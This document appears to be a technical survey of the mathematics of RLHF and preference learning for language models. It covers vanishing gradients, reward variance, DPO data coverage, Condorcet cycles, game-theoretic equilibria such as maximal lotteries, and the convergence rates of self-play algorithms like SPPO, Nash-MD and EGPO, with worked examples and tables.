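Ordinary policy gradient methods, including PPO, sample answers and raise the probability of those with above-average rewards. For a tabular policy, the gradient for each answer is

π(y) · (r(y) − average reward).

Suppose nearly all the policy's answers have the same low reward. For these answers, the second factor is close to zero. A much better answer would have a large second factor, but if the policy rarely gives it, its first factor is close to zero. Training then makes almost no progress, even though the policy is poor.

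Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that the size of the gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the 2/3 power of the reward's standard deviation. The result holds for any model that generates text one token at a time. The constant depends on the length of the answers and on how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. The same bound applies to PPO at the start of each iteration.

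The delay can be enormous. Suppose a good answer has a reward of 1, all others have a reward of 0, and the model initially gives the good answer once in 10,000 attempts. If a single parameter controls the good answer's probability, exact policy gradients take about 10,000 units of training time to raise it to 50%, while supervised training on the good answer takes about 10. Razin, Zhou and colleagues prove a similar gap for linear models.

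A higher learning rate doesn't solve the problem. Adam, a commonly used optimiser, rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so a prompt whose answers earn nearly equal rewards still contributes much less than other prompts. On NarrativeQA, a dataset of questions about stories, the team's models reached an average training reward of 0.10 with PPO alone and did worse at higher learning rates. Adding a round of supervised training before PPO raised the reward to 0.54. A supervised round with only 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the usual steps still gave 96% of the full round's reward. This suggests that the supervised stage in pipelines like InstructGPT's also helps by making good answers common enough for reinforcement learning to find. However, the experiments used small models and no rewards learned from human feedback.

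An accurate reward model can cause the same stall. Developers usually measure accuracy as the share of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly, which ignores how far apart the scores are. A reward model that scores three answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 may rank them perfectly and still give the policy very little to learn from. Razin, Wang and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average true reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer.

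For tabular policies, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks nearly every pair wrongly can be fast if it scores one good answer far above the rest. Which reward model works better also depends on the starting policy, because the scores have to separate the answers that policy gives.

The experiments used Pythia-2.8B, with a strong reward model as the gold reward model. Compressing the gold scores without changing their order produced a perfectly accurate reward model with a variance of 0.11. Five reward models trained in the usual way had variances between 0.31 and 0.63 but ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answers correctly. The compressed model raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate ones did. In the first couple of passes through the data, a learned reward model worked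 better than the gold model. In longer runs, however, the gold reward levels off sooner with a learned reward model and may fall.

DPO avoids this problem only if the data include a pair with a rare but good answer. The gradient on that pair is then strong from the first step, however seldom the policy gives the answer.

### An answer that never appears in the data

Coverage is how well the data include the answers a policy would give. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where the answers in the data come from the reference policy, and measures coverage by the ratio π(y) / π_ref(y). Global coverage requires this ratio to stay below some constant for every answer and every possible policy. Since a policy could put all its probability on one answer, the reference policy must give every answer some minimum probability. Local coverage requires such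 a limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO and IPO need global coverage to guarantee a good policy, while local coverage is enough for RLHF with a bounded reward model. They call RLHF "online" because the policy generates new answers during training. People don't have to judge those answers, and the reward model can be trained on the same fixed dataset that DPO uses.

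A policy can minimize the DPO loss while putting most of its probability on an answer missing from the data, because the loss doesn't constrain that answer's probability. Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference policy almost always answers A or B, giving C only once in a million times, so C never appears in the data. A policy whose implied rewards for A and B are both 0.1 too low still has the right gap between them, so it has the lowest possible DPO loss. But lowering both rewards by 0.1 multiplies the probabilities of A and B by e^(−1), which leaves them with a total of 37%. The other 63% goes to C. If the reference policy never gives C, the new policy's KL divergence from it is infinite.

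This proves that DPO's loss permits a terrible policy, though training does not necessarily reach it. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, show that if each answer is treated separately, a gradient step raises an answer's probability when its real win rate is higher than the policy implies and lowers it when the win rate is lower. As Pan and colleagues also proved, an answer missing from the data gets no update in that case, so the danger comes from the parameters that answers share in a neural network.

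RLHF's reward model has no data on C either, and may score it too high. But RLHF computes the KL penalty on the current policy's own answers, so the penalty rises as soon as the policy starts giving C. If the scores lie between −R and R, the final policy's KL divergence from the reference policy can't exceed 2R/β, because the final policy must do at least as well on the objective as the reference policy. In the example, if the reward model mistakenly scores C one point above A and B, the optimal policy still gives C only about 2% of the time.

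But at β = 0.05, the same mistake would make the policy give C 99.8% of the time. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on the KL divergence still allows the ratio between the two policies to be exponentially large, so RLHF's guarantee is useful only if the local coverage constant is reasonably small.

Song and colleagues tested whether the missing KL penalty explains RLHF's advantage by adding it to DPO. Their hybrid, HyPO, samples unlabelled answers from the current policy and uses them to penalise KL divergence from the reference policy. In a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5% as judged by GPT-4 and a KL divergence of 49, compared with 44.4% and 69 for DPO. HyPO still did worse than published results for PPO, so the penalty probably accounts for only part of RLHF's advantage. Song and colleagues suggest that the reward model may also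 generalise better.

Data can't realistically cover every possible text, but models that generalise may need less coverage. If rewards and policies are linear in known features, the data have to cover those features, not every answer. Song and colleagues construct a dataset that lacks the best answer, yet DPO makes that answer more likely without raising the probability of any answer in the data.

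### How on-policy data improves its own coverage

On-policy DPO is the alternative to a dataset with good coverage. It trains in rounds, each on new comparisons between the current policy's answers. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that this can reach the target with far fewer judgements than offline training.

The proof assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, bounded rewards, and a policy that is linear in known features and can represent the optimum. If each batch is large enough, the first round brings the policy closer to the target. Answers from this closer policy cover the target better, so the next batch is more informative and brings the policy closer still. The distance shrinks by a constant factor per round until the noise in a single batch limits the accuracy. The loss must keep the original reference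 policy throughout, because replacing it each round would apply the same reward repeatedly.

Let C be the worst coverage constant among the possible starting policies, R the greatest possible distance between the policy's parameters and the target's, and ε the distance the developer will accept. In the worst case, any offline method, which learns only from the starting policy's answers, needs at least on the order of C/ε² judgements. On-policy DPO needs roughly the larger of R²/ε² and C · log(R/ε). With C = 1,000, R = 4 and ε = 0.1, these formulas give 100,000 judgements offline and about 3,700 on-policy. The formulas omit constants and some logarithmic factors, so only the difference in scale is meaningful.

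Even with on-policy sampling, the first batch needs about C judgements, and C can grow exponentially with R. If the starting model almost never gives a good answer, on-policy DPO is unlikely to find one, for much the same reason that policy gradients stall. Kim, Yun and colleagues therefore also propose drawing half of each batch from a fixed set of prompts and answers chosen to cover all the features. This removes the dependence on C and needs only two rounds, but the developer has to solve a design problem for every prompt.

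Another way to find rare answers is to favour those whose rewards are still uncertain. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, add a bonus to the estimated reward of such answers. They prove that the total shortfall over T rounds grows only as log T, for the KL penalty and many alternatives to it. The result assumes a finite list of candidate reward functions that includes the true one. Calculating the bonus requires solving a difficult optimisation problem in every round, so they also propose a simpler sampling rule, with a final shortfall of order 1/T.

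Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which offline learning needs only on the order of 1/ε judgements. This is consistent with the 1/ε² above because the two results measure error differently. In the earlier work, ε is the shortfall on the penalised objective, which equals β times the KL divergence from the optimal policy. In the result from Kim, Yun and colleagues, ε is a distance between parameters, and near the target the KL divergence is roughly proportional to the square of that distance.

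### Neural networks, adaptive optimisers and imperfect preferences

The proofs that training can stall apply to real language models more directly than the proofs that it can be fast. The minimum training time proved by Razin, Wang and colleagues holds for any network that generates text token by token, although the proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps. The proofs of fast rates for DPO assume tabular or linear policies, for which the loss is convex. In a neural network, the loss is generally not convex in the parameters, and an update for one answer affects others. Kim, Bai and colleagues found that training a model on a single pair made the preferred answer more likely, as their theory predicts, but training on many pairs made many of the preferred answers less likely.

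Uniform sampling over all answers is also impossible in practice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible answers of ten tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. Most of the proofs also assume plain gradient descent or an exact solution in each round. None of the DPO rates above covers Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. Experiments can partly fill this gap. For example, Razin, Zhou and colleagues found that policy gradients still stalled under Adam.

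The assumption about preferences is harder to relax. Kim, Yun and colleagues assume that judgements follow the true preferences exactly, and note that with an imperfect judge, the policy converges to the judge's preferences. If no set of scores fits the preferences, the DPO optimum depends on which answers people compare. On-policy training changes those answers every round, so the target changes with the policy. A proof that the policy gets closer to a fixed target then no longer applies.

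## Proofs about cyclic preferences: where a reward model fails and an equilibrium can replace it

When no set of scores fits people's choices, the optimum of RLHF and DPO depends on which answers people compare. A Condorcet cycle is the clearest case, because every reward model gets at least one of the cycle's majority preferences wrong. The preference game uses the comparison probabilities directly, and it has an equilibrium for every preference matrix.

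### When scores can represent the majority

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, when no two answers tie, a reward model can rank every pair of answers the way the majority does if and only if the preferences contain no Condorcet cycle.

To see why the absence of cycles is enough, we can start with any answer, move to one that beats it, and keep going. Without a cycle, this path never returns to an earlier answer, so it must end at an answer that nothing beats. Since there are no ties, that answer beats all the others. We give it the highest score, set it aside and repeat with the rest. We only have to check groups of three answers, because every longer cycle contains a cycle of three. For example, if A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, then either C beats A, which makes A, B, C a cycle,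 or A beats C, which makes A, C, D a cycle.

Matching the majority's choice on every pair is much easier than matching the win rates. The earlier example with 100 annotators has no cycle, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C agree with the majority on every pair. But no Bradley-Terry scores reproduce the percentages, and under equal sampling the best-fitting scores put B first. Training can therefore fail to produce a reward that orders every pair correctly, even when one exists.

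Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, produced this failure in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. In their synthetic data, three people in five rank blue first, red second and green third, while the other two rank red first, green second and blue third. Blue is the Condorcet winner, but red wins more comparisons overall. After RLHF with PPO, the model answered red almost every time. When the team removed green, which nobody ranks first, a model trained the same way answered blue.

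### Why cycles become near-certain in theory

Liu and colleagues also prove that cycles become almost unavoidable as the number of answers grows. They assume at least three labelers, each of whom ranks all the answers at random according to a Luce model. Each answer has a positive weight, and a labeler draws the first-place answer with probability proportional to its weight, then the second-place answer from those remaining in the same way, and so on. If the weights stay between fixed bounds, the chance that the majority preferences contain no cycle shrinks exponentially with the number of answers.

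For example, with three labelers and equal weights, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings for any three answers produce a cycle, or about 5.6%. If 300 answers are divided into 100 separate groups of three, the rankings within different groups are independent, so the chance that no group has a cycle is (17/18)^100, or about 0.3%. Unequal weights change each group's chance of a cycle, but that chance stays above some fixed minimum.

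The proof by Liu and colleagues does not fully support their conclusion that reward models will almost always fail to capture human preferences. In a Luce model, the chance that a labeler ranks one answer above another is the first answer's weight divided by the sum of both weights. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the logarithm of each weight as the score, so scores fit the population's preferences perfectly, and if all the weights differ, a large enough panel would show no cycles. The cycles in the theorem arise because the majority of a small panel is a noisy measure of opinion, and among enough answers some of the errors form a cycle. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that the public's preferences are cyclic, though it is a good reason not to treat the votes of three labelers as the population's true preferences.

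A cycle among poor answers may not matter. In one of the paper's examples, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but a fourth answer, D, beats all three with between 51% and 53% of the vote, which makes it the Condorcet winner. The cycle means that no reward can rank every pair correctly, but reward training still puts D first when the answers are sampled equally. Very uneven sampling can make it put the wrong answer first. If A, the weakest of the four, makes up more than 62.5% of the sampled answers and the others share the rest equally, C overtakes D, because 54% prefer C to A and only 53% prefer D to A.

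### Why the preference game has an equilibrium

Munos and colleagues use the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, to show that the preference game has an equilibrium. The theorem implies that a player who must announce a policy before the other chooses is at no disadvantage, as long as both can randomise and only the policy, not the answer drawn from it, is known in advance. Both players have the same options and their win rates add up to 100%, so the highest win rate each can guarantee is 50%. Some policy therefore wins at least half the time against every opponent.

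The argument requires a finite number of possible answers, which a length limit ensures. It also requires that the players can use any mixture of two available policies. Policies stored as tables meet this requirement, but a neural network of a given size may be unable to represent the mixture.

Without a KL penalty, the game can have many equilibria. If two answers tie with each other and beat everything else, any split between them is an equilibrium. Munos and colleagues prove that a KL penalty leaves exactly one. Each player's score is then its win rate, minus β times its own KL divergence from the reference policy, plus β times its opponent's. If two different policies were both equilibria, each would score exactly one half against the other and against itself. An equal mixture of the two would have their average win rate, but its KL divergence would be lower than the average of theirs,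 because KL divergence is strictly convex. The mixture would therefore score more than one half against either of them, but no policy can do that against an equilibrium.

The penalised equilibrium satisfies the formula for IPO's optimum, except that w(y) is the answer's win rate against the equilibrium policy rather than against the answers in the data. The policy appears on both sides of the equation, so one has to solve for it. But the solution doesn't depend on how often each pair appears in the data, so on-policy training can change which answers people compare without changing it, provided that there are enough judgements to estimate the whole preference matrix.

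In practice, developers estimate the matrix with a preference model, a network that takes two answers and returns the probability that people prefer the first. When Munos and colleagues tried this on summaries, their preference model at its best agreed with human ratings about 78% of the time, slightly more than the 76% for a reward model of the same size.

### A cycle worked out in full

Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 80% prefer C to A. A person with a consistent ranking can hold at most two of these preferences, so if everyone were consistent, the shares would add up to at most 200%. They add up to 210%, so some people must be judging inconsistently. The game works the same way whether or not people's judgments are consistent.

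In a cycle of three, each answer's weight in the equilibrium is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. Measured from an even split, B beats C by 10 points, C beats A by 30 and A beats B by 20. The weights of A, B and C are therefore in the ratio 10 : 30 : 20, or 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. The table shows how each answer does against this mixture.

| Answer | Against A (weight 1/6) | Against B (weight 1/2) | Against C (weight 1/3) | Against the mixture |
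|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 70% | 20% | 8.3% + 35% + 6.7% = 50% |
| B | 30% | 50% | 60% | 5% + 25% + 20% = 50% |
| C | 80% | 40% | 50% | 13.3% + 20% + 16.7% = 50% |

No answer beats the mixture, so no other policy does either, since every policy is some combination of these three answers. B gets the most weight because only B beats C, and without enough B an opponent could win by always answering C.

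Reward training gives a very different result. If people compare each pair of answers equally often, the average win rates, counting each answer's comparison with itself as a tie, are 46.7% for A, 46.7% for B and 56.7% for C. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put C about 0.41 above the other two. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, the optimal policy answers C 97% of the time, and a smaller β brings it closer to 100%. Yet in 60% of comparisons, a policy that always answers B beats one that always answers C, while the fitted scores imply that 60% of people prefer C to B.

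### When the equilibrium mixes answers

Liu and colleagues prove that, with no penalty and no ties, the equilibrium is a single answer exactly when there is a Condorcet winner. A policy that always gives the winner beats any other policy. If there is no winner, every answer loses to some other answer, so always giving the same one can't be an equilibrium. A mixture of two answers can't be one either, because the preferred answer would beat the mixture. The equilibrium must therefore mix at least three answers.

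More generally, one can sort the answers into tiers so that every answer in a higher tier beats every answer in a lower one. Each tier is either a single answer or a cycle. The equilibrium puts weight only on answers in the top tier, and cycles in lower tiers don't affect it. Some answers in the top tier may also get no weight.

The chance of a Condorcet winner among randomly ranked answers falls as the number of answers grows. Under the same Luce assumptions, and ignoring logarithmic factors, this chance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers for three labelers, and nearly inversely proportional to the number itself for large panels. Liu and colleagues therefore expect the equilibrium to preserve a variety of answers. This also depends on the size of the panel. In a Luce model whose weights all differ, the answer with the largest weight is the Condorcet winner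 in the whole population, so a perfect estimate of the population's preferences would lead the unpenalised game to a single answer.

*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies games whose payoff is a function of the true preference probability. This function can also describe a preference model's systematic errors. To find a Condorcet winner, the payoff only has to be on the correct side of the value for a tie, so overestimating a 51% majority as 90% would not change the result.

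In a cycle, though, the size of the margins determines the mixture. If the preference model in the worked example predicted that B is preferred to C 55% of the time instead of 60%, A's weight would fall from 17% to 9%. With a prediction just above 50%, the equilibrium would be about 60% B and 40% C. Just below 50%, C would appear to be a Condorcet winner, and the equilibrium would jump to always answering C.

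### Maximal lotteries

Voting theorists call this equilibrium a maximal lottery, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues trace it to work by Germain Kreweras in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984. Research on learning from comparisons also calls it a von Neumann winner, after John von Neumann's minimax theorem. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the preference game leads to a maximal lottery even if some people have no preference between two answers, as long as those people choose at random.

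Maximal lotteries resist distortion by near-copies, which matters because language models can phrase the same answer in many ways. If the data in the worked example contain three paraphrases of B that tie with one another, the equilibrium still gives A one sixth of the time, C one third and the paraphrases together one half. But under equal sampling, A's average win rate rises to 56% and C's falls to 50%, so reward training switches from C to A.

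By Arrow's theorem, no non-dictatorial rule for ranking three or more options meets a short list of reasonable conditions. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt that maximal lotteries are the only rule to satisfy a version of these conditions adapted to lotteries.

In the experiment with colours, the team also trained Gemma by self-play, using a method designed to approach the equilibrium. When three in five voters ranked blue first, this model answered blue almost every time, whether or not green was an option. When the synthetic preferences formed a symmetric cycle, it gave each colour about a third of the time, while the model trained with RLHF settled on one arbitrary colour. Gemma had only three one-word answers to choose from, so the experiment confirms the theory in a case where the solution is easy to calculate.

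### Large minorities and strength of preference

The equilibrium can give no weight to the preferences of a very large minority. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes the simplest case, in which slightly more than half of people prefer one of two answers. Without a penalty, the equilibrium always gives the majority's answer, as RLHF does, and a tiny change in opinion can reverse the result.

Even a mixture needn't reflect how many people favour each answer. Suppose 45% of people rank the answers A, B, C, 30% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. The equilibrium gives A 50% of the time, B 10% and C 40%. B gets a quarter of C's weight even though more people rank B first. Shi, Liu and colleagues prove that no smooth payoff based on the pairwise probabilities can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches a chosen spread of preferences, even if the Bradley-Terry model holds.

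The preference matrix also doesn't record how strongly each person prefers one answer to another. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies how much average utility can be lost as a result. In its model, each person gets a utility between 0 and 1 from each answer. People choose between two answers according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference in utility multiplied by a number s. The larger s is, the more reliably people choose the answer they like better. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method produces.

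If each person judges only one pair, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)),

and the equilibrium achieves this bound. The bound is about 1.08 for s = 1, 2.5 for s = 5 and 5 for s = 10. For large s, the worst case for RLHF and DPO is at least about twice as bad. With a limit on the KL divergence, their distortion can grow exponentially with s, while the equilibrium keeps the same guarantee.

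The loss arises because people choose so reliably that their judgements don't reveal how much they care. Suppose s = 10, 51% of people get a utility of 0.5 from A and nothing from B, and the other 49% get 1 from B and nothing from A. Nearly everyone chooses the option they prefer, so A wins 50.7% of comparisons and the equilibrium always gives A. Average utility is then 0.255, compared with 0.49 if everyone were given B. RLHF has the same problem, so the loss is a limit of comparison data and not a reason to prefer reward models.

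The guarantee also applies only to the population as a whole. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends it to groups by letting the policy depend on what the system knows about the user, such as their settings. If half of users want one answer and half want another, any single lottery satisfies people half the time on average, while a policy that can distinguish the groups can satisfy everyone. The paper's algorithm approaches the same bound for every group on a list fixed in advance, even if the groups overlap.

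They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person and measuring utility with held-out ratings. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for the ordinary equilibrium. The improvement depends on choosing groups that predict what people like.

### How the penalty changes the equilibrium

The KL penalty makes the equilibrium unique but also moves it. In the worked example with a uniform reference policy, the equilibrium at β = 0.01 is about 16% A, 49% B and 35% C, which is close to the unpenalised one. At β = 0.1, C rises to 44% and B falls to 37%, so C replaces B as the most common answer. An opponent that always answers C would win about 52% of comparisons against this policy, so the policy is an equilibrium only because the penalty also applies to that opponent.

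The penalised game and RLHF can have different solutions even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. With only two answers, the game's equilibrium equals IPO's optimum, which responds much more weakly to a clear majority than RLHF's optimum does. The game and RLHF agree on the best answer as β approaches zero, but developers use a positive β.

### Letting a second policy see the first answer

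A user usually receives a single answer drawn from the lottery. In the worked example, one user in six gets A, even though 80% of people prefer C to A. Two users who ask the same question may also get conflicting answers, which could be a problem where consistency matters.

Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a game in which a leader answers first and a follower, having seen that answer, tries to give one that people prefer. The leader tries to choose an answer that will do well against the follower's reply. Without penalties, the leader gains nothing by randomising because the follower sees the answer itself, so there is always a solution in which both players are deterministic. If each player has a KL penalty and the reference policy gives every answer some probability, the solution is unique.

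In the worked example, the best reply to A wins 80% of the time, the best reply to B wins 70%, and the best reply to C wins 60%. The leader therefore chooses C, and the follower replies with B. Reward training also favoured C under equal sampling, but the leader's choice doesn't depend on the sampling. If there is a Condorcet winner, the leader always chooses it. The leader's deterministic answer has a weaker guarantee than the equilibrium mixture, since C wins only 40% of the time against its strongest opponent and the mixture wins half the time against any opponent.

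The follower can also help a user who doesn't like the first answer, because replying to its own previous answer each time takes it through the whole cycle, from C to B to A. Pásztor and colleagues compare this with repeated draws from the equilibrium lottery of a symmetric cycle. A user's favourite appears within two answers 67% of the time with the follower and 56% with the lottery. Within three answers, the figures are 100% and 70%. The comparison is unfair to the lottery, which would do just as well if it never repeated an answer. If there is a Condorcet winner, the unpenalised follower can do no better than repeat it, which doesn't help a user in the minority.

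In tests with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, the leader's answers tied with those of a model trained towards the equilibrium. The follower's revisions beat the leader's answers 60.5% of the time, according to a learned preference model. The follower has the advantage of a second attempt, but other models mostly made the leader's answers worse when they revised them.

With an 8-billion-parameter model, the follower won 44.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 after a correction for length, and the leader won 35.0%. However, the follower scored only 61.9% on IFEval, which tests whether answers obey instructions that a program can check, while the leader scored 71.7%. Pásztor and colleagues prove that their training algorithm converges on average for policies stored as tables, but leave last-iterate convergence as an open problem.

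## Algorithms that seek the equilibrium: proved rates and tests on language models

Every preference game has an equilibrium, but self-play, the most natural way to look for it, can move the model away from it. In self-play, the model answers a prompt several times, a judge compares the answers, and training makes the winners more likely. The judge is usually a preference model or a reward model standing in for people. Because the model is its own opponent, the opponent changes with every update.

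### Why plain self-play circles

The standard form of self-play is the multiplicative weights update:

π_new(y) = π(y) · exp(η · w(y)) / Z.

Here w(y) is the win rate of answer y against the current policy, η is the step size, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that self-play preference optimization (SPPO) approximates this update for language models. SPPO estimates each answer's win rate from a few comparisons, then uses a squared loss to bring log(π_new(y)/π(y)) close to η times the amount by which the win rate exceeds one half.

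In a game of rock-paper-scissors where A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, the equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time. If the policy starts with 50% A, 25% B and 25% C, and η = 2, then A wins against it 50% of the time, B 37.5% and C 62.5%, so the first update makes C more likely and B less likely. The table shows what happens as the updates continue.

| Step | A | B | C | Duality gap of the current policy | Duality gap of the average so far |
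|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 21% | 18% | 61% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 14% | 76% | 10% | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| 14 | 87% | 7% | 7% | 0.80 | 0.08 |

After 14 steps the policy has favoured C, then B, then A again, but it now gives A 87% of the time instead of 50%. Each update is a straight step tangent to the policy's current circle, so it ends slightly outside that circle. Near the equilibrium, the policy's distance from it grows by about 15% per step at η = 2 and by 0.04% at η = 0.1, so smaller steps slow the drift but don't stop it.

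The average policy behaves much better. With suitably small steps, its duality gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T steps. If some answer kept beating the average by a fixed margin, its accumulated gains would grow in proportion to the number of steps until the policy consisted almost entirely of that answer, which could then no longer beat it.

Deploying the average is impractical because it requires keeping every checkpoint. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 1,000 checkpoints would need about 16 terabytes. Averaging the checkpoints' parameters instead doesn't generally produce a model that outputs the average of their probabilities.

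If there is a Condorcet winner, circling isn't a problem. The winner beats every other policy more than half the time, so its probability rises at every step if the steps are small enough. The remedies below therefore matter most when the judge's preferences are cyclic.

### Pulling the policy towards the reference

A KL penalty adds a pull towards the reference policy at every step:

log π_new(y) = (1 − ηβ) · log π(y) + ηβ · log π_ref(y) + η · w(y) + constant.

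Iterative Nash policy optimization (INPO) approximates this update by minimizing a squared loss on pairs of answers, so it does not need to estimate a win rate for each answer.

The policy spirals inwards if the pull outweighs the outward drift. In rock-paper-scissors with a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, a policy near the equilibrium gets 100 times closer in about 80 steps at the best step size. At β = 0.01 this takes about 7,700 steps, and the policy spirals outwards again at any step size above 0.24. A weak penalty keeps the equilibrium close to the unpenalised one but makes it much harder to reach.

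Nash-MD, an algorithm by Munos and colleagues, also changes the opponent. It blends the current policy with the reference policy by averaging their log-probabilities with weights 1 − ηβ and ηβ. It then starts the update from this blend and uses win rates against the blend instead of against the current policy. In rock-paper-scissors at β = 0.1 and η = 2, when the policy is close to the equilibrium, each step shrinks the remaining distance by about 8%, compared with about 1% for penalised self-play against the current policy.

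Munos and colleagues prove that, with suitably decreasing steps, the KL divergence between the penalised equilibrium and the last policy is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). Reducing this bound to 0.01 takes about 80,000 steps at β = 0.1 and 8 million at β = 0.01. The bound doesn't depend on the number of possible answers, which is unusual among these results and valuable for language models. The proof assumes a policy stored as a table and exact win rates.

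INPO also has a proof that its last policy approaches the penalised equilibrium, with an error of order 1/T. But Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, point out that the proof relies on an unverified assumption that the policy stays close to the reference policy throughout training.

Learning the preferences from samples makes the equilibrium harder to find. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) constructs a game in which the number of samples INPO needs grows exponentially as β shrinks. At β = 0.01, with fewer than about 1.8 billion samples, the duality gap stays above a fixed constant with at least 90% probability. INPO learns only from answers that its own policies produce, so it can miss a rare answer that would beat them.

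Their remedy, exploratory Nash preference optimization (ENPO), trains a second policy to produce answers where the data poorly determine the main policy's probabilities. Its guarantee does not depend exponentially on 1/β, but the number of comparisons per round grows roughly with the cube of the round number.

### Moving the anchor

The methods above aim at the penalised equilibrium. To reach the equilibrium of the original game, magnetic preference optimization (MPO) moves the anchor. It trains with a penalty towards an anchor policy, periodically replaces the anchor with the current policy, and continues. Once the policy approaches the equilibrium for a given anchor, it satisfies

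π(y) = π_anchor(y) · exp(w(y)/β) / Z.

If moving the anchor no longer changes the policy, then π equals π_anchor, so w(y) must be the same for every answer the policy gives. As long as the policy still assigns some probability to every answer, no answer beats it, so it is an equilibrium of the original game.

In the cycle worked out earlier, a penalty with β = 0.1 and a uniform anchor made C the most common answer instead of B. Moving the anchor to that penalised equilibrium and solving again makes B the most common answer again (13% A, 44% B and 43% C) and reduces the unpenalised duality gap from 0.045 to 0.032. Repeating this brings the policy closer to the original equilibrium, but the final policy no longer has a penalty keeping it near the original reference model.

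*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) keeps the original penalty and adds a temporary one for moving away from a recent policy. Each proximal step finds the equilibrium of the game with both penalties, and the next temporary penalty is measured from that equilibrium. Once the policy stops changing, the temporary penalty has no effect, so the method still aims at the equilibrium for the original β.

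The extra penalty makes each subproblem much easier. In rock-paper-scissors with an original β of 0.01 and a temporary penalty of 0.1, self-play near the subproblem's solution can reduce the remaining distance by about 6.5% per step. Four exact proximal steps bring the policy about 90 times closer to the final equilibrium. If each requires dozens of self-play steps, the total is a few hundred steps instead of 7,700.

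The practical version, Nash Prox, solves each subproblem only approximately. It keeps a slowly moving average of the model's parameters and penalises distance from that average while training on fresh pairs. This requires one extra model in memory rather than a collection of checkpoints.

Tiapkin and colleagues also prove convergence for some policies whose answers share parameters. Self-play alone needs a sufficiently large β, but the proximal version does not. The proof requires a condition on the gradients that rules out getting stuck far from the solution, and they show that this condition holds for only some kinds of policy. The batches must also grow during training, because noise in an update changes both the policy and its opponent.

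### Looking one step ahead

Extragradient preference optimization (EGPO), by Zhou and colleagues, also counters the drift, by anticipating the opponent's next move. It makes a trial update using win rates against the current policy, then returns to the starting point and makes the real update using win rates against the trial policy.

Without a penalty, looking ahead reverses the drift in rock-paper-scissors. From the same start and with η = 2, it brings the policy to 31% A, 35% B and 34% C after 14 steps, with a duality gap of 0.03, compared with 0.80 for plain self-play. Each look-ahead step needs two sets of win rates, but 28 steps of plain self-play would still leave the policy much further from the equilibrium.

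Zhou and colleagues prove that, with a penalty, each step multiplies the last policy's KL divergence from the equilibrium by at most 1 − ηβ. Random errors in the win rates don't change this rate, but they add a constant to the bound, proportional to their variance divided by β. To reach a duality gap of δ in the original game, one sets β in proportion to δ. Each step then reduces the error by a fraction of only about ηδ, so the number of steps is of order 1/(ηδ), up to logarithms.

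This step count depends implicitly on the number of answers, N, because the proof requires η to be at most 1/(β + 2N + 1). With three answers, η can be about 0.14, but with the roughly 10^47 possible ten-token answers, η must be so small that the guarantee is useless in practice.

Optimistic multiplicative weights update (OMWU) has no penalty and reuses the trial policy from the previous step for the next trial update, so it needs only one new set of win rates per step. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that OMWU's last policy converges linearly to an equilibrium of the original game. It also compares the known rates for several methods. In the next table, ONPO is based on optimistic mirror descent, which also predicts the next opponent.

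| Method | Steps for a duality gap of δ | Order of magnitude at δ = 0.01 | Which policy the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | δ⁻² | 10,000 | Average |
| MPO | δ⁻² | 10,000 | Last |
| ONPO | δ⁻¹ | 100 | Average |
| EGPO | δ⁻¹ | 100 | Last |
| OMWU | log(1/δ) | 5, after an initial phase | Last |

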